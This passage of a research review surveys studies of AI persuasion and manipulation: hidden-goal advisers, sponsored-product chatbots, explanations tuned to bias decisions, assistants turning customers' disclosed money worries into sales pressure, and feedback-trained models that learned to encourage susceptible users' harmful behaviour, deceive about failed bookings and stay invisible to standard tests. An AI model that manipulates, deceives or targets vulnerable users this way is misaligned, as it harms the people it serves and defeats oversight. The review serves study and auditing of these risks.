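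Even if a model reproduces a group's average bias, that doesn't show which people have it. *Twin-2K-500* covers decision biases, but in most of its experiments, as in Pilli and Nallur's, each person saw only one version of a problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reanalyses 12 such comparisons and separately measures how well the twins match the average effect and how closely their answers follow those of individual people.

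### Traits from what people say

Park and colleagues also used the interviews to predict the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Predicted and actual traits had a correlation of 0.83, but this was calculated differently from the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues reported, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.83 comes from comparing the five traits within each person, so it mainly measures how well a twin predicts which of someone's traits are high and which are low.

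Much of a personality profile is the same for nearly everybody. In Toubia and colleagues' data, the average score was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A model that predicts the average profile for everyone can therefore correlate highly with each person's scores across traits without distinguishing any two people. Digital twins given only demographic facts already reached a within-person correlation of 0.73.

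The interviews appear to add less when measured by average error. On the five-point scale, the error was 0.65 for predicting the average for everyone, 0.57 for predictions using the interview, and 0.30 for people who took the test again. The interview therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between predicting the average and retaking the test. Adding the survey reduced the error to 0.47, which closed about half of the gap.

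The content of the interviews mattered more than the style. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with summaries that removed how people spoke, the correlation fell only to 0.82. This is evidence that a model can learn something about personality from what people say about themselves, but it doesn't show that the inferred traits help predict anyone's decision biases.

### Learning from a user's feedback

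Kirk and colleagues tested fine-tuning on the feedback of real users. The original PRISM study had collected 68,371 ratings of AI replies from 1,500 people, or about 46 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- The original model, a small version of Llama.
- A model that received a description of the user in its prompt.
- A model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together.
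- A model fine-tuned on the same ratings, with a separate vector for each user.

The last model doesn't learn each vector from scratch. It mixes a set of components that all users share:

user's vector = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

Only the weights w are specific to the user, so there are fewer numbers to estimate from the ratings. The model processes the resulting vector before the conversation, as if it were ten extra pieces of text.

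Training uses pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. The margin is how much more the tuned model favours the preferred reply than the original model did. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −a × ln σ(margin with the user's vector) − (1 − a) × ln σ(margin with a generic vector)

where σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and a sets how much weight the individual's vector receives. The generic vector learns what users tend to like in general, and the model can use it for people it has no data about.

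People preferred both fine-tuned models to the original and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the model with individual vectors did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings, so most of the benefit came from learning what people like in general. The small number of ratings per person may have limited the gain from individual data, and people's tastes may have changed in two years. The model without individual vectors could also adapt somewhat to its users, because what people ask about partly indicates which answers they like.

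The fine-tuned models also became wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, because people rewarded these traits in short conversations. Such feedback shows what users like in a reply, but not how they weigh losses or delays, or whether a default would sway them.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users, with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 people based on their profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real people did, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. Compared with real users, they also raised different subjects, resembled one another more, and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen.

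A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore choose the best model overall and still be wrong about which users it suits. A steering policy trained on simulated users could also learn to rely on the position of a reply, which matters much less to real people.

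## Whether assistants can influence users by exploiting what they learn

Influencing a user may require less knowledge than predicting their decisions, because an assistant chooses what to recommend, which facts to mention and how to describe them. In some experiments on influence, the assistant received only what the user typed, while in others it also received the user's age, income, values or heart rate.

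### Hidden goals without a profile

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. The decisions concerned money, such as what to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after the conversation.

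One adviser tried to help the person. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a harmful option. A third had a hidden goal and a set of established manipulation strategies, such as charm and guilt.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
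| Switched to the best option (money) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (money) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, which would reduce the effect of the hidden goal from 33 percentage points to about 27. Either way, a hidden goal alone had a large effect, and adding strategies didn't increase it. But with only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference.

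The strategies may have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to detect, since more of the people who discussed money with it mentioned signs of one. Nobody had asked them about this, so others may have noticed without saying so. Most people still described the manipulative advisers as helpful.

Those decisions had no consequences, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a real book to receive. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that put those books near the top, 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people in the last group reported noticing any bias.

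Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share to 55.5%, which wasn't a significant drop. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%, and the percentage of people who noticed a bias fell to 14.6%. Concealment therefore roughly halved the chatbot's influence, measured as the increase over the 20% expected by chance.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what people would have chosen on reflection. After picking a book, participants could keep it or trade it for a dollar. About a third kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. They then learned which books were sponsored and were offered the same choice again. Among people who had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. So most of those who kept the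 book stood by their choice. But since most people preferred a dollar to the book, they may not have cared much which book they picked.

Google DeepMind ran a larger test of manipulation with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. They instructed one version of the model not to deceive people and the other to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

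In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate. In the investment conversations, the manipulative version did significantly better on only one of four outcomes, strengthening a view people already leaned towards. In the health conversations, it reversed more people's opinions than the other version, but the model had less influence there overall.

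Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when the person was already resisting.

Both studies suggest that an assistant with a goal gains little from a general list of manipulation tactics, but neither tested tactics chosen to suit a particular person.

### Explanations chosen with a model of people

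The language models in these experiments chose what to say without a fitted model of how people respond. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) presented a system that used one. Among systems that give advice, it is the closest counterpart to the policies that steered people by controlling rewards.

In one of their four tasks, people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation, which gave each fact in the profile a number for how strongly it counted for or against a high income. The system worked in three steps:

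1. Between 42 and 80 people per task made 15 decisions each, with ordinary explanations or randomly altered ones. A small neural network learned to predict their decisions from the facts of the case, the recommendation and the explanation.
2. For a new case, the researchers picked a target decision. Starting from random numbers, the system adjusted the explanation little by little to raise the network's probability that a person would make that decision.
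3. A penalty discouraged explanations that contradicted the recommendation. If the AI recommended "above $50,000", the numbers had to add up to more than zero.

Suppose the AI recommends "above $50,000" for a woman, and the honest explanation gives +0.5 for her education, +0.2 for her working hours and −0.1 for her occupation, which add up to +0.6. If the AI instead showed +0.1, +0.1 and −0.15, the total would still be positive, but the case for a high income would look so weak that a reader might reject the recommendation.

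Li and Yin used the system to make people's decisions discriminatory. In the income task, the target predictions were high incomes for men and low incomes for women. In another task, they were "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white defendants. Li and Yin tested the explanations on 65 to 92 new people per task and compared error rates between the two groups being judged. The chosen explanations made decisions significantly less fair than two standard kinds of explanation did. The same method improved decisions in most tasks when the targets served the user.

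People generally failed to notice anything wrong with the explanations, but each person saw only one kind and so had nothing to compare it with.

The network was a population model, and everyone who judged a given case saw the same chosen explanation. It predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task. Accuracy can be high simply because people tend to accept an AI's recommendation, so these figures are weak evidence that the network had learned how people use explanations. The experiment also compared the chosen explanations with honest ones but not with a simple trick, such as shrinking every number that supports an unwanted answer, which might have worked nearly as well.

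Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested persuasion without fitting a model of people. They had language models write persuasive explanations for wrong answers and showed them to more than 200 people, who trusted these answers almost as much as correct ones. The most convincing explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. The result suggests that a competent writer can mislead people without a model of their decisions, although people may not act on an answer they trust.

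### Adding personal details to the same advice

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) is an unusually direct comparison of personalised and generic advice. The researchers asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The stocks were real but anonymised, and chosen so that any ranking was defensible. In each conversation, the AI argued for a ranking assigned in advance.

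The study varied two kinds of personalisation separately. With context-based personalisation, the AI connected its arguments to the person's values and circumstances, such as their age, job, income and household. With style-based personalisation, it adapted its way of talking to their personality. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. The generic AI also knew the person's first ranking and their reasons for it, so the experiment measured what a personal profile adds to that knowledge.

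With context-based personalisation, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The difference is 24 points, give or take about 12. Style-based personalisation had no clear effect. With it, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

People can change their ranking without moving closer to the AI's. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock moves. If a person ranks the stocks B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, the distance is 2, because A and B each move one place. The largest possible distance is 4. With context-based personalisation, people moved 1.48 closer to the AI's ranking on average, compared with 0.98 without it. Their rankings changed by 1.72 in total, compared with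 1.02. So the personal details added 0.70 to the total change but only 0.50 to the net movement towards the AI's ranking.

People also rated how likely they would be to invest in each stock, on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversation raised ratings of the AI's first choice relative to its last by 27.6 points with context-based personalisation and 27.4 points without it. The AI's arguments had a substantial effect on the ratings, but the personal details added almost nothing. Those details may have changed the order of stocks that people rated almost equally. The study doesn't support a general claim that personalisation doubles an AI's influence.

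People who received context-based personalisation could tell that the AI was using their details. They reported more influence on their decision, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or its advice as better. A company that surveys its users only about trust could therefore miss a change in how much its assistant sways them.

### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Other studies of personalised messages have found anything from no benefit to a clear one, partly because they use different comparisons. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, people debated an issue with either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion over a persuader without personal data. But according to Rahman and colleagues, the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure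 doesn't isolate the effect of personal data on an AI's persuasiveness. The experiment still offers some support for such an effect, since GPT-4 without personal data was only about as persuasive as people.

The apparent benefit of personalisation can also depend on what it is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested three kinds of donation appeals: generic ones, ones tailored to the recipient and ones tailored to somebody else. The wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worst. The correctly tailored ones raised more than the generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. An experiment that compared only correct and wrong tailoring could therefore make personalisation look beneficial when the main effect was harm from a bad match.

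Rahman and colleagues did not include a comparison group in which the AI used another person's profile. Such a group would show whether the AI needed the participant's own details or whether arguments about any plausible saver's life would have worked as well.

Personal details are also more relevant to some decisions than to others. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) personalised an AI's political arguments using people's demographic data or initial attitudes, by adding this information to the prompt, fine-tuning the model or training it with personalised rewards. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this personalisation had only a small effect compared with changes such as different training or rhetorical strategies. A person's age may reveal little about which political argument will convince them. But age and income are real reasons to prefer one stock to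 another as a long-term investment, which may be why these details had more effect in the stock experiment.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Sandra Matz and others, in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles. People rated these messages as more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more. But ratings don't always match behaviour, as the stock experiment showed, so a study that measures only how persuasive people find a message may overstate or understate its effect on what they do.

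*Tailored to you* followed 992 people through five days of conversations with a chatbot about relationships. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People's views of the chatbot changed over the five days, but mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and responded to advice. None of the chatbots had a hidden goal, so the study can't show whether users would become easier to steer after a longer history with a chatbot.

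### Responding to a hidden signal

A sensor can track how a person responds from moment to moment, which a profile of their usual traits can't do. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

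On a seven-point scale, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. In the first two conversations, before people knew the chatbot could read the signals, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive when it did. In the last two, after the researchers had told them, the difference was 0.33 points. The study found no clear sign that knowing about the sensing reduced its effect on opinions, but with only 24 participants it could easily have missed such a reduction.

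The measurements may not explain the whole effect, because the chatbot without them also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, and that alone could have made it more persuasive. An earlier test by the same team provides some evidence that the data mattered. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both data and instructions, 15.1% when it had only instructions and 2.8% when it had only data. However, the chatbot could adapt to a signal without reading it correctly. A fairer comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

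None of the experiments described so far measured someone's decision bias and then chose a message to exploit it. They used demographic facts, values, personality, stated reasons or bodily signals. A direct test would measure a bias in each person, such as how strongly they weigh losses, and then compare messages matched to that measurement with generic messages and with messages matched to someone else's. Without such a test, we can't tell how much more influence an assistant would have if it knew a person's biases.

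### Using what a customer reveals

Users often reveal a weakness without being tested for it. For example, someone asking an airline's chatbot about a refund may mention that money is tight. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether assistants use such remarks to serve the company that runs them. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations, each with two options.

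They first recorded which option a model recommended when it had no goal. They then made the other option the company's hidden goal, so that any increase in recommendations for it would come from the company's instructions. Each customer message also had two versions. In one pair, the customer said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Other pairs covered anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask.

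A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the option, decide immediately or stop asking others. Jiang and colleagues measured targeting as

targeting = increase for the vulnerable customer − increase for the matched customer

where each increase is the change in the share of exploitative replies when the model receives a goal. Suppose the share rises from 2% to 18% for customers who are short of money and from 1% to 7% for those who aren't. The increases are 16 and 6 percentage points, so targeting is 10 points. The subtraction removes any general tendency to bring up the customer's situation when selling.

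Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 did so using anxiety or money problems that users had disclosed. Among nine open models, which anyone can download and run, targeting was 10.4 points for money problems and 6.7 points for anxiety. Lack of knowledge had the opposite effect (−3.4 points), and having nobody to ask had no effect.

When the company also offered the models points for success in its instructions, the figures for money problems and anxiety rose to 15.8 and 11.6. In those instructions, the company asked the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, as in the design of the hidden-goal advisers in the study by Sabour and colleagues. The advisers with the plain hidden goal in that study may therefore have modelled the user to some extent.

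Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instructions, so developers can evidently train models that rarely do this. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it more often, but less often in response to money problems than to the matched statement. The newest Gemini model in the study showed some of the strongest targeting, at 21.6 points for money problems and 19.4 for anxiety.

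The study measured what assistants wrote to invented customers, not how real customers responded. It shows that many models will turn a personal disclosure into a sales argument when a company gives them a goal, but not that this argument works better than a generic one. The models also didn't have to discover the vulnerability, because the customer stated it in a single sentence.

An outside auditor could detect some of this behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate exploitative promotion from ordinary promotion. The best one was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. Tracing a promotion to the company was harder when the model had instructions to hide its goal. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. An auditor may therefore be able to show that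 a reply exploits a customer's situation but not that the company asked for it.

### Learning from ratings whom to mislead

An assistant can also learn to exploit users without instructions to do so. Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and a developer can train a model to earn better ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the consequences with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. Their training loop had four steps:

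1. The model talks with many simulated users, played by a language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks with simulated users again, and the process repeats.

Training can teach an assistant to exploit information about users if some feature of the conversation correlates with better ratings for a certain kind of reply, even if nobody builds an explicit model of what users believe or want.

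In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a small group gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Background information about these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to the rest.

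Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose sound advice earns an average rating of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.2 from susceptible ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9. The average ratings for three possible policies are then:

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.116 |
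| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the overall average by only 0.014, but it raises susceptible users' ratings from 0.2 to 0.9. If the model can distinguish these users from others, it can learn from their ratings without changing how it treats everyone else. Otherwise, encouragement lowers ratings far more than it raises them.

The trained model was a population model that distinguished users only by the text it received about them. It needed that text to target them, so this is an unusually clear case of information about a person making them easier to influence. However, the researchers had built both the susceptibility and the clue to it into the simulated users. The experiment shows that training can find and use such a pattern where one exists, but not how common the pattern is among real people.

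Williams and colleagues found the safeguards they tried only partly effective. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in a setting where the assistant booked tickets, it learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of booking instead when trained with it.

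Common tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the targeting. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored about the same on these tests as the original model. A developer who looks only at average scores could conclude that training on ratings had done no harm.

Later work confirms parts of this picture with real users or real products. Kirk and colleagues found flattery after training on real people's ratings, which suggests that ordinary ratings reward some of the same behaviour but doesn't show that a model learned to single out vulnerable people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that OpenAI disclosed sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, as a risk of learning from user feedback. It also shows that users can influence models, since a few malicious users can spread false information through a model's answers by rating them strategically.

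Williams and colleagues did not run their loop on real people, which they say would be costly and could be unethical. A company that already trains on its users' ratings could still check for targeting without experimenting on anyone. It could give the trained model the same message with different background information about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, and compare the replies.
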